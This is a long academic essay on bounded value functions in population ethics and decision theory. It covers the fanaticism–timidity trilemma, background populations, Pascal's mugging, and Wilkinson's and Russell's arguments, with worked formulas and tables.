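$$f(Z + x) \approx f(Z) + f'(Z)\,x + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(Z)\,x^2$$

The first term is the same for every option. The second is proportional to $x$, so if the third is small enough to ignore, the view ranks gambles by their expected amount of good, just as linear value does. Compared with the second term, the size of the third is

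$$\frac{|f''(Z)|}{2 f'(Z)}\, x$$

For $f(W) = W/(1+W)$, a linear approximation at background value $Z$ overstates the value of adding $x$ by a fraction $x/(1+Z)$. If the background is a million utopias, it overstates the value of adding even a thousand more by only about 0.1%.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* concludes from this kind of reasoning that if the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, value is still linear for all practical purposes. The next table shows that this depends on the shape of the value function. Each entry is the value of adding 1,000 utopias divided by the value of adding one. If value were linear, every entry would be 1,000.

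| Background, in utopias | $W/(1+W)$, limit 1 | $\tanh$, limit 1 | $\tanh$, limit 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 1.2 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 1.2 | 999 |

A large background straightens the first function but not the second. Far out on its curve, $\tanh$ approaches its limit exponentially, and

$$\tanh(Z + x) - \tanh(Z) \approx 2e^{-2Z}\left(1 - e^{-2x}\right)$$

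The background appears only in the factor in front, so it reduces the value of everything humanity does by the same proportion, and one utopia still has most of the value of a thousand. The argument for near-linearity therefore needs either a function that approaches its limit slowly or a limit that is high compared with what humanity can add. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses $\tanh$, which approaches its limit quickly, as its own example of a bounded value function.

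The size of the background depends mostly on whether there is life elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas report that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humanity could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are out of reach. If $f(W) = W/(1+W)$ and there are 153 other regions as large and as good as ours, a linear approximation would give the value of even filling every reachable galaxy with utopias to within 1%.

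But nobody knows that civilisations are common, and a small chance that they aren't can account for most of the expected value. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that a million utopias exist elsewhere and a 0.1% chance that humanity is alone. On the same function, adding a thousand utopias is only about twice as valuable as adding one, because nearly all the expected value comes from the unlikely case in which humanity is alone. For value to be nearly linear, the chance of being alone would have to be well below one in a trillion. This seems to me the best answer to Forethought's argument, although it means accepting the strange verdict in Lingering Doubt on a cosmic scale.

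### Average and variable-value views in large worlds

Views on which average welfare matters are affected differently, because they depend on the number of unaffected individuals as well as how much good their lives contain. Tarsney and Thomas multiply $10^{11}$ wild mammals by a death rate of 10% a year and the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, which gives $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ past mammals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least $5 \times 10^{20}$. If a typical small animal's lifetime welfare is close to zero, these lives may add little to total welfare, but they have a large effect on the average.

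Suppose a background of $m$ individuals has average welfare $c$, and someone adds $n$ people with average welfare $w$. The overall average changes by

$$\frac{mc + nw}{m + n} - c = \frac{n(w - c)}{m + n} \approx \frac{n(w - c)}{m} \quad \text{when } m \text{ is much larger than } n$$

This is proportional to $n$, so average utilitarianism ends up behaving like critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of $c$. Tarsney and Thomas prove this and the same result for variable-value views. They call this convergence, meaning that if the additive view ranks two populations, the other view ranks them the same way once the background is large enough. Several egalitarian views converge with prioritarianism in the same sense.

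A large background population can therefore reverse average utilitarianism's preference for raising ten billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 over creating new people at 1.5. If the background contains $10^{13}$ animals with an average welfare of zero, average utilitarianism starts to favor creating new people at about the same number of new people as total utilitarianism does.

On average utilitarianism, the size of the background population greatly affects the importance of survival. Suppose there is a present generation of $10^{10}$ people with a welfare of 1, a possible future of $10^{17}$ people with a welfare of 2, and a 50% chance that a catastrophe prevents that future. Tarsney and Thomas's figures imply that lowering the present generation's welfare by 1% would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by half a percentage point with no background population, by about one in 400,000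 with $10^{13}$ background individuals, or by about one in two billion with $10^{20}$. The last figure agrees with the additive view.

Convergence also undermines the main reason people adopt these views, which is to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If the background population is large enough and its average welfare is zero, these views imply that adding more than about ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.1 is better than adding ten billion with a welfare of 100. If the background average is positive, adding people with positive welfare can be worse than adding people with negative welfare.

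One view that does not converge with an additive view ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. The weights shrink exponentially, much as the slope of $\tanh$ does. In a large world, this view implies that adding one excellent life just below the best existing ones can do harm that no number of still better lives could make up for. Tarsney and Thomas call this implication crazy, which seems fair.

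### Limiting only what humanity adds

A defender of limits could leave out lives that the agent cannot affect. One proposal counts only welfare in the agent's causal future, the part of the universe that the agent's actions can reach. This excludes the ancient Egyptians and distant aliens. But accepting it means giving up the simple idea that people have reason to make the world better, since an act could improve the agent's causal future while making the world as a whole worse.

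The proposal also makes plans unstable. Suppose value is $W/(1+W)$, and three utopias' worth of good will exist during the next century whatever anyone does. At the end of the century, an agent will choose between one more utopia for certain and a coin flip between four more and none. Today the flip has the higher expected value (0.81 against 0.80), so the agent plans to take it. A century later, the first three utopias are in the past and no longer count, so the certain utopia has the higher expected value (0.50 against 0.40). The agent abandons the plan, though its values are the same and it has learned nothing new. Tarsney and Thomas describe a similar conflict between two average utilitarians who act at different times. The two utilitarians share all their information but still bring about an outcome that both rank below one they could have reached together.

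A second proposal puts the limit on the difference humanity makes:

$$V = f(W_{\text{with humanity}} - W_{\text{without humanity}})$$

Unaffected lives appear in both totals and cancel out. The limit matters only if it is low enough for humanity to get fairly close to it. But this kind of view violates stochastic dominance, a principle that many people who reject separability would still want to keep.

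One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher probability of reaching some level. It seems obvious that a dominating prospect is better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give an example with a fair coin, here with a larger prize. The entries are the total goodness of the world:

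| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| First intervention | 20 | 10 |
| Second intervention | 10 | 1,000 |

The first intervention has equal chances of an outcome worth 10 or 20, and the second has equal chances of one worth 10 or 1,000, so the second dominates. But the first makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while the second makes a difference of either 0 or 1,000. If $f(d) = d/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the difference made, the first scores 0.91 and the second just under 0.50. The second would still score below 0.5 if the 1,000 were replaced by any larger number, because $f(d)$ is always below 1.

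Such preferences can also lead groups to worse outcomes. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to a tenth of a life, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed. Under the same $f$, each person values the safe project at 0.66 and the risky one at 0.40, so both choose the safe one. Together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good, but two risky projects would have saved four lives for certain.

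Greaves and colleagues argue that caring about one's own difference can't express pure benevolence, which is what a theory of the value of outcomes is supposed to capture. They don't say that caring about it is always wrong. Someone might want their life to matter in that way.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, suggests ranking the possible results of each option from worst to best, then comparing worst with worst and best with best. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, the first intervention 10 and 20, and the second 10 and 1,000. The differences from doing nothing are 10 and 10 for the first intervention and 10 and 990 for the second, so the second is better, as stochastic dominance requires. But the result now depends on how good the rest of the world might be, and the proposal was meant to remove this dependence on unaffected lives. St Jules also mentions the alternative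 of giving up stochastic dominance and requiring only that an option be better when it is at least as good in every state and better in some. In the coin example, the second intervention is worse if the coin lands heads, so this weaker principle doesn't rule out choosing the first. Someone who defends limits on the value of the difference humanity makes probably has to take a position like this.

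### Whether badness has a limit

The cases so far have involved positive welfare. *Beyond Existential Risk* introduces a future called common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is coming, and someone could build a technology that has some chance of painlessly ending civilisation before that future begins. If the technology fails, there will be ten times as many victims.

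If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if its chance of success is above 90%. A lower limit on value can greatly reduce the required chance. Suppose the value of $b$ infernotopias is $-\tanh(b)$. One infernotopia is then worth −0.76 and ten are worth almost exactly −1, so a 24% chance of success is enough. If three infernotopias are already on the way, a 0.5% chance is enough, despite a 99.5% chance of multiplying the number of victims by ten.

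Few people would accept that. *Beyond Existential Risk* claims more generally that, however bad a future is, someone could always make it twice as bad by making it much larger. Beckstead and Thomas are also sceptical of any lower limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Ten hells do seem about ten times as bad as one, even if ten utopias may not seem ten times as good as one.

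A defender can partly answer this by placing the lower limit very far away. The intuition shows that badness keeps growing over the range people imagine, and a distant limit allows that. If badness is limited at a million infernotopias instead of one, ten of them are almost exactly ten times as bad as one. The insensitivity then reappears only for futures with millions of infernotopias, but nothing about those futures suggests that the additional victims should count for less.

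### Adding goods and bads separately or together

A future will probably contain both goods and bads, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining them. Let $g$ be the amount of good and $b$ the amount of bad, in units that cancel on a linear view. *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes two methods:

$$\text{Separate: } V = f(g) + f(-b) \qquad\qquad \text{Joint: } V = f(g - b)$$

To compare them, let $f(W) = W/(1+|W|)$. This function approaches 1 as $W$ goes to infinity and −1 as $W$ goes to negative infinity. It puts a single common-sense utopia ($W = 1$) halfway to the upper limit.

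Suppose a civilisation fills all $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. All but one contain something as good as common-sense utopia, and the last contains something as bad as common-sense utopia is good. On the separate method, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.5, so the one bad star system halves the value of the whole future to 0.5. Ten bad star systems would reduce it to 0.09.

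A defender might accept this, since a solar system full of suffering is a horror on a scale that nobody has ever seen, and it isn't absurd to think that happiness elsewhere can't make up for it. It is harder to accept that this whole civilisation is no better than one common-sense utopia around one star, which also has a value of 0.5. Raising both limits to a million utopias helps, because it then takes a million bad star systems to halve the value. But that is still only one part in $10^{16}$ of the civilisation. With limits that high, common-sense utopia is also worth only about a millionth of the best feasible future, so the view no longer explains the intuition that made a limit attractive.

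The joint method handles this case well. One bad star system cancels one good one, and the rest are worth almost exactly 1. The method runs into trouble when goods and bads nearly balance. Suppose a million galaxies contain only bads and another million contain only goods, in equal amounts. The total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star raises the balance to 1 and the value to 0.5. Forethought calls this scale tipping. In a future with about $10^{18}$ inhabited star systems, one of them makes the difference between a future no better than extinction and one halfway to the best.

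Part of the oddity comes from exact cancellation, which also occurs if value is linear. The extra utopia then also turns a worthless future into a good one, but only a very slightly good one. A defender can add that nobody could know the balance precisely enough for one star system to matter to a decision. If the balance might be anywhere within a billion systems of zero on either side, one more utopia raises expected value by only about a billionth. This makes the view easier to act on but doesn't make the outcomes themselves easier to rank, because they still contain a million galaxies of suffering, which the view treats as if they had never existed.

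*No Easy Eutopia* doesn't consider a third method here, the variable-value view, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One bad star system in $10^{22}$ barely changes the average, so the first future keeps nearly all its value. In the balanced future, one extra utopia leaves the average very close to zero, so the value stays close to zero too. The view handles both cases better than its rivals do. But the infernotopia case is a problem for it, because once the population is large enough for the function to be flat, a hell ten times as large has the same average and therefore almost the same value.

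### Why a limit on goodness alone can favour extinction

If the evidence for an upper limit is fairly good and the evidence for a lower limit is poor, it seems natural to limit goodness but not badness. Under the separate method, one star system of suffering, counted as −1, would then cancel all the good in every other star system. The joint method avoids this, but both methods have a more serious problem.

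Suppose a future close to the upper limit is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and each star system of extreme suffering is worth −1. The worst feasible future fills every reachable star system with suffering and is worth $-10^{22}$. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of the worst future given survival, and every other future reaches the limit, the expected value of survival is

$$(1 - \varepsilon) \times 1 - \varepsilon \times 10^{22}$$

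This is negative if $\varepsilon$ is greater than about $10^{-22}$. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that, on such a view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. A single galaxy of suffering, with about $5 \times 10^{11}$ star systems, also makes the value negative if its probability is above two in a trillion. It would take extraordinary confidence to put the probability below that, especially since, according to the essay, a few future actors might deliberately try to maximise what is bad. If value were linear, the best feasible future would be worth $+10^{22}$, which could easily outweigh a small chance of the worst.

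A defender of limits could reply that ranking extinction above survival doesn't make it permissible to kill anyone, for the same reasons that it may be wrong to gamble with other people's lives. They could also reply that extinction might not prevent the suffering, because aliens might settle the same galaxies if humanity died out. Forethought notes that an alien civilisation could have a greater chance of going very badly than ours. But this second reply depends on an uncertain claim about aliens, and a defender of limits would presumably want human survival to be good even if nobody else would take our place.

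The more direct answer is to restore a lower limit, but far below zero. If badness stops at −1,000,000, survival has positive expected value as long as the chance of a future near that limit is below about one in a million. People could reasonably disagree about whether the chance is that low. The drawback is that, with $f(-b) = -b/(1 + b/10^6)$, suffering in two billion star systems counts as only 0.05% worse than suffering in one billion.

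## Fanaticism about tiny probabilities of enormous value

Dropping the limit may avoid these problems, but it lets an enormous payoff outweigh everything else, however improbable the payoff is. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, and after an hour the person has made 50,000 trades.

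| Trades | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | $10^{1,000}$ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | $10^{10,000}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 50,000 | $10^{50,000}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ |

The person almost certainly dies that night. Each trade looked like a clear improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

### The trilemma and its proof

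Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness: for any sure payoff $x$ and any probability $p$ above zero, there is a finite payoff $y$ such that $y$ with probability $p$ is better than $x$ for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a slight loss of probability, there is some payoff for which a slight loss can't be made up by any increase in size.
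- Non-transitivity: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof shows that a transitive ranking that is not timid is fanatical. Let $(x, p)$ be a gamble that yields $x$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The proof starts with any sure payoff $(x_0, 1)$ and any target probability $p$, however small.

1. Choose a descending list of probabilities $1 = p_0 > p_1 > \dots > p_n = p$ in which each step is a slight loss. The list can always be finite. If a loss of 0.1% counts as slight, 27,618 steps are enough to get below one in a trillion.
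2. Because the ranking isn't timid, some payoff $x_1$ makes $(x_1, p_1)$ better than $(x_0, 1)$, some $x_2$ makes $(x_2, p_2)$ better than $(x_1, p_1)$, and so on down the list.
3. By transitivity, $(x_n, p)$ is better than $(x_0, 1)$. Since $x_0$ and $p$ could have been anything, the ranking is fanatical.

The steps can get below any positive probability, rather than shrinking and stalling just above it. Probabilities just above and just below any given level count as close to it, so one step reaches the level and the next goes below it.

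The proof does not use expected value, and the payoffs can be years of life, lives saved or anything else that can increase without limit. A ranking can be timid about one good and fanatical about another. For example, someone might think that extra years eventually add almost nothing to the value of a single life, but that each extra life always adds as much value as the first. A parallel trilemma applies to bad outcomes, where fanaticism means accepting any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.

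The philosopher Larry Temkin has defended giving up transitivity. Anyone who ranks gambles with a value function can't do this, because if one number is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. They have to choose between fanaticism and timidity.

### Why this is a choice about an upper limit

Under expected value theory, a ranking is fanatical exactly when value has no upper limit. Let getting nothing have the value 0. If value is unbounded, then for any payoff $x$ and probability $p$ there is a payoff $y$ worth more than $1/p$ times as much as $x$, so

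$$p \, v(y) > p \cdot \frac{1}{p} \, v(x) = v(x)$$

and the gamble is better. Conversely, if the ranking is fanatical, there is for every $n$ a payoff $y$ for which a $1/n$ chance of $y$ is better than $x$. Then $v(y)$ is more than $n$ times $v(x)$, and since $n$ can be any number, value has no limit.

A limit makes the person on their deathbed stop trading at some point, and a higher limit makes them stop later. Suppose $x$ years have the value $x/(1 + x/K)$, which never reaches $K$. If $K$ is a thousand years, the person stops after 6 trades, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. At that point no number of years would justify losing another 0.1% of the probability, because a million years already have more than 99.9% of the greatest possible value. If $K$ is a billion years, they stop after 12 trades, with a 98.8% chance of a trillion years.

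Those seem like sensible places to stop. But with a limit of $10^{10,000}$ years, the person makes 10,003 trades and is left with a chance of about 1 in 22,000. That ranking is timid by the definition, but it would hardly satisfy someone who finds fanaticism repellent.

### Pascal's mugging

The devil states the probabilities honestly, but in other cases people have to estimate them, and anyone can promise anything. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. Even with three arrows instead of four, the number would be a tower of exponents, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, more than 7 trillion threes high.

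Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that assigned probabilities by a version of Solomonoff induction, a formal Occam's razor under which a hypothesis that takes $k$ bits to specify gets a prior probability of roughly $2^{-k}$. A short program can specify $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$, so mentioning that number makes the threat only a little more complex. The threat's probability is minute, but not nearly small enough to offset the size of the number, so the threat would dominate the AI's decision.

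Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with Blaise Pascal as the victim of a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with ten times the money in it. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money instead. Pascal replies that this larger promise is much less believable. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal gives a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion that he has them and will keep any promise, however large. So the mugger only has to name a large enough number. He offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

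Pascal's first reply was on the right lines, but it works only if belief falls fast enough. Let $p(N)$ be the probability that the mugger will keep a promise of $N$ happy days, and suppose that it falls like a power of $N$:

$$p(N) = c N^{-a} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{expected days} = N \times p(N) = c N^{1-a}$$

If $a$ is below 1, the expected number of days still grows without limit as the promise does. With $p(N) = 1/\sqrt{N}$, Pascal gives a promise of $10^{18}$ days a chance of only one in a billion, but its expected value is a billion days. If the expected value is not to grow, doubling the promise has to at least halve the probability, however large the promise becomes. A prior based on description length doesn't do this, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

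Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require large computations, but called it a hack. Such a penalty would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since that universe would take less computation. Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* quotes a comment by Robin Hanson that people had also discussed giving a low prior to states in which many people are hurt. A rule strict enough to stop the mugger would be awkward because it would also override evidence about how many people we could affect. If nobody could ever have more than a $1/N$ chance of affecting $N$ people, the chance that anyone now could affect a future of $10^{32}$ people would be at most $10^{-32}$, no matter what astronomers discovered about the stars within reach.

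An upper limit on value can protect Pascal's wallet without restricting what he believes. If the chance of receiving the promised reward is 1 in 10 quadrillion, he refuses every offer when the limit is below 10 quadrillion happy days, but he can still lose his wallet when the limit is much higher. Better priors can't resolve the trilemma, because it concerns which gamble is better once the probabilities are given.

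### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues for fanaticism, which most philosophers treat as a reason to reject any view that implies it. In his example, someone can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better. He doesn't assume expected value theory, but he does assume that every additional happy life adds the same amount to the value of an outcome.

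He first tries to weaken the opposing intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In other experiments, many people treated a 1% risk as no risk. This is good evidence that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, but it also weakens the argument from the devil's trades. Someone who can't feel a 0.1% loss of probability will find every trade attractive, even if 50,000 of them together are ruinous.

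Wilkinson's simplest argument is a version of the trilemma's proof, and he grants that rejecting its key premise might seem a minor drawback. He puts more weight on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some probability $\varepsilon$ and some payoff $v$, no payoff with probability $\varepsilon$ is better than $v$ for certain. There are then two possibilities.

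If an $\varepsilon$ chance of some huge payoff is better than a smaller sure payoff $v'$, we can multiply both payoffs by a number large enough that $v'$ exceeds $v$. The sure payoff is then at least as good as the gamble, which violates Scale Independence. For example, the bounded function $W/(1+W)$ ranks a 10% chance of 1,000 utopias above a hundredth of a utopia for certain. When both payoffs are multiplied by 100, it ranks one utopia for certain above a 10% chance of 100,000.

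Or perhaps an $\varepsilon$ chance of a payoff, however large, is never better than a sure payoff, however small. Then there must be two probabilities between $\varepsilon$ and 1, as close together as one likes, such that no payoff at the lower probability is better than even the smallest payoff at the higher one. Rankings that ignore probabilities below a threshold have this feature.

The second possibility is hard to accept. The first is much less troubling for someone who believes in an upper limit, because rejecting Scale Independence just means accepting what they already think, that a utopia adds less when there are already many others. Wilkinson replies that a unit of moral value must always be worth one unit. That is true, but it doesn't follow that each utopia adds the same number of units.

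### The Egyptology and Indology arguments

Wilkinson's last two arguments concern lives that nobody can affect. They rely on stochastic dominance and on what he calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known amount of good to every possible outcome never changes which gamble is better. If this principle were false, people might have to learn how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding what to do today.

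Surprisingly, when the background value is uncertain, a gamble can be more likely than a safe option to reach any given total. Suppose the safe option saves one life for certain and the gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000. Let the background, the total value of past events measured in lives, follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1,000, which is symmetric with exponential tails. For levels below the middle of this distribution, saving one life multiplies the chance that the total falls short by $e^{-1/1000}$, a reduction of 0.09995%. The gamble reduces that chance slightly more, by about 0.099995%, because one time in a thousand it adds enough to reach the level almost regardless of the past. The gamble's advantage is larger above the middle. For example, it makes a total of at least 10,000 about 23 times as likely as the safe option does.

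With the background included, the gamble gives a higher chance of reaching any given level, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. The same holds for any sure payoff $v$ and any probability $\varepsilon$, if the background has a scale of at least $v/\varepsilon$ and the prize is large enough. The underlying result is due to Christian Tarsney.

So someone who rejects fanaticism prefers the safe option in some cases when they know the past, but must prefer the gamble if they are uncertain enough about ancient Egypt. This is Wilkinson's Egyptology objection. In the Indology objection, the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and years of research could remove it. If Background Independence holds, the person knows they will conclude that the gamble is no better than the safe option, whatever the research finds. Yet until they do the research, they must judge the gamble better.

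A value function with both an upper and a lower limit never leads to this strange way of thinking. Its expected values are always finite, and the expected value before the research is the average of the expected values after each possible finding. So if the gamble would be no better than the alternative whatever the research found, it is no better now. Such a function violates Background Independence instead, but its defenders already had to accept that its rankings depend on unaffected lives.

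A value function can have an upper limit and still satisfy Background Independence. One example is $1 - e^{-W}$, for which a known background multiplies every difference in value by the same factor. In expected value theory, only linear and exponential functions satisfy the principle, and an exponential function with an upper limit has no lower limit. If $W$ is measured in common-sense utopias, an outcome as bad as twenty utopias are good has a value of about −485 million on this function. A 1 in 100 million chance of that outcome outweighs any amount of good. Keeping both the upper limit and the principle therefore means being fanatical about bad outcomes.

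### Russell's objection

Wilkinson's arguments and the distant-galaxy case both rely on the idea that unaffected lives shouldn't change which option is better. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2023) tested the general form of this idea, which allows any uncertain background, including one correlated with the options. This form supports fanaticism, assuming that a much larger chance of many more happy lives is better than a much smaller chance of fewer. But if only the number of happy lives matters, it also contradicts stochastic dominance.

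The contradiction involves the St Petersburg game, which yields 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Let option H play the game if a coin lands heads and yield nothing if it lands tails, and let option T do the reverse. They have the same chances of the same outcomes, so they are equally good. Now add an exact copy of H, settled by the same coin and the same game, in a distant galaxy:

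| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here and H there | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |
| T here and H there | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |

The lower row stochastically dominates the upper one, so T is better than H given what is happening in the other galaxy, even though the two are equally good by themselves.

Russell considers two ways to resolve this inconsistency. One is to apply separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism, but it's unclear why anyone should believe it except on grounds that equally support the general principle.

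The other option is to keep full separability and deny that enough good in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in another. If each of two galaxies has its own bounded value function and the results are added, separability and stochastic dominance both hold, and fanaticism is false. But location then matters. If each galaxy's value is $W/(1+W)$ and each utopia has $W = 1$, two utopias in the same galaxy are worth 0.67, but one in each is worth 1. It is hard to see why moving a utopia to the next galaxy should make the universe 50% better. And if the number of galaxies could grow without limit, the total value would be unbounded.

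Russell found a similar problem for the Indology argument, which relies on the principle that if X would not be better than Y whatever one learned, X is not better now. Fanatics violate this principle. They hold that some gamble with only finite payoffs is better than every certain finite payoff. Take two independent gambles of this kind and add one life to every outcome of the first. Before either is resolved, the first is better than the second by stochastic dominance. But once one learns the first gamble's outcome, the unresolved second gamble is better, whatever that outcome is. Russell shows that restricted versions of the principle, with stronger supporting assumptions, do favour fanaticism. Neither argument persuades him, and he says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

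### Later replies

Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* responds by restricting separability to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options. The restricted principle doesn't apply to Russell's table, because a copy of H is perfectly correlated with H. The Laplace distribution example still works, so the restricted principle and stochastic dominance together imply fanaticism.

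They imply much more, because whenever one option has a higher expected amount of good than another, some independent background makes the first stochastically dominate the second. The restricted principle therefore implies almost every ranking that linear value implies, including that a coin flip between three common-sense utopias and extinction is better than one utopia for certain. Anyone who rejects that ranking has a reason, unrelated to tiny probabilities, to reject the principle.

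Wilkinson recognises that this rules out defending the restriction by appeal to ordinary attitudes to risk, so he suggests a different defence. Once someone learns how an independent background turned out, they always face the same two options, with a constant added to every outcome. If they would make the same choice whatever they learned, they should make that choice before learning it. This is plausible if adding a constant never matters, but that assumption is Background Independence, which people who accept limits in both directions have already rejected.

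*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three principles: that betterness never runs in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. A bounded function that never stops increasing respects all three, so it can't satisfy all of these intuitions. It violates one in a case called Lingering Doubt, where its upper limit favours a policy that helps only if a conspiracy theory is true.

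### A small loss that no gain can make up

Timidity has a drawback that doesn't involve unaffected lives. Beckstead and Thomas use an enormous payoff that is unlikely from the start to answer the defence that, with so much at stake, it might be reasonable to refuse even a slight loss in the payoff's probability.

Let $P$ be a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which depends on a raffle. A timid ranking might hold that $P$ is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Now change $P$ a little at a time:

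| Gamble | Lives saved with probability 9.9% | Lives saved with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $P_1$ | 10,000 | 999 |
| $P_2$ | 100,000 | 998 |
| $P_{1000}$ | $10^{1003}$ | 0 |

Each step saves ten times as many lives in the likelier case and one fewer in a case that is 99 times less likely. Every step seems an improvement, so by transitivity $P_{1000}$ is better than $P$. But $P_{1000}$ is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives, so under the timid ranking at least one step is not an improvement.

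Suppose the value of saving $N$ lives is $N/(1 + N/10)$. Then the first five steps are improvements and the sixth is not. In $P_5$, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 100 million lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 995. Reducing the 995 to 994 lowers the expected value by $9.91 \times 10^{-8}$. Replacing the 100 million with any larger number raises it by less than $9.90 \times 10^{-8}$, so no number of extra lives can make up for the loss.

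A limit of ten lives is absurdly low, but higher limits have the same problem at larger numbers. With a limit of ten million lives, it arises if $P$ saves a billion lives and each step gives up a million of them. This seems to me a real drawback, though the failing step involves numbers far beyond the limit, where intuition is least reliable. Beckstead and Thomas say something similar in defence of fanaticism.

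### What the trilemma shows about value

Someone who accepts expected value theory and rejects fanaticism must accept an upper limit on the value function. But preferences between gambles define that function, so the limit may reflect an attitude to risk as well as a view about how good outcomes are. One person might say that a billion utopias are barely better than a thousand. Another might say that they are a million times better, but that it's wrong to give up a guaranteed good for a small chance of them. If the second person ranks gambles by a bounded function of total good, the two can agree about every gamble.

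Choices between gambles can't show which of them is right about goodness. Showing this requires another way to measure how much better one outcome is than another, and Russell notes that not every theory provides one.

The trilemma also has little bearing on the outcomes that humanity could actually bring about. If the best feasible future is $10^{21}$ times as good as common-sense utopia, a linear value function favours a gamble on it over a sure utopia only when its chance is above $10^{-21}$. A function whose limit is a million times the value of that future would give the same ranking in almost every such case, although it is timid and the linear function is fanatical. Within that range, the right choice depends on whether value flattens out well before $10^{21}$ utopias, and the devil's later tickets provide no evidence about that.

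The difference returns if the range itself is uncertain. If someone with linear value gives even a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance to physics that would allow $10^{200}$ utopias, they have to rank a gamble on that possibility above a guarantee of the best feasible future.

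## Other ways to avoid fanaticism, and uncertainty about which view is right

The limit that stops the devil's trades may reflect an attitude to risk instead of a view about how good outcomes are. On this approach, goodness doesn't depend on gambles and has no limit, and the billionth utopia adds as much of it as the first. Only utility, the number whose expected value ranks gambles, is limited.

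### Limited utility without limited goodness

Expected utility theory lets utility be any increasing function of goodness. If the function flattens towards a limit, the resulting ranking of gambles isn't fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas call this approach "pure" risk aversion. Its defenders no longer have to say that people in later utopias matter less than people in earlier ones.

The ranking of gambles stays the same, however, so distant galaxies still affect what is best to do here. The attitude to risk also has to be extreme, even when no tiny probabilities are involved. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a fair coin settles the outcome:

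| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{10}$ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | $10^{80}$ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Suppose the utility of $x$ happy years is $10^8 \tanh(x/10^8)$, and a second of misery is as bad as a second of happy life is good. If the coin lands heads, B's extra years add less than $10^{-78}$ to utility. If it lands tails, B's extra second of misery lowers utility by about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The theory therefore ranks A above B, even though choosing A means giving up an even chance of living $10^{70}$ times as long to avoid one second of misery.

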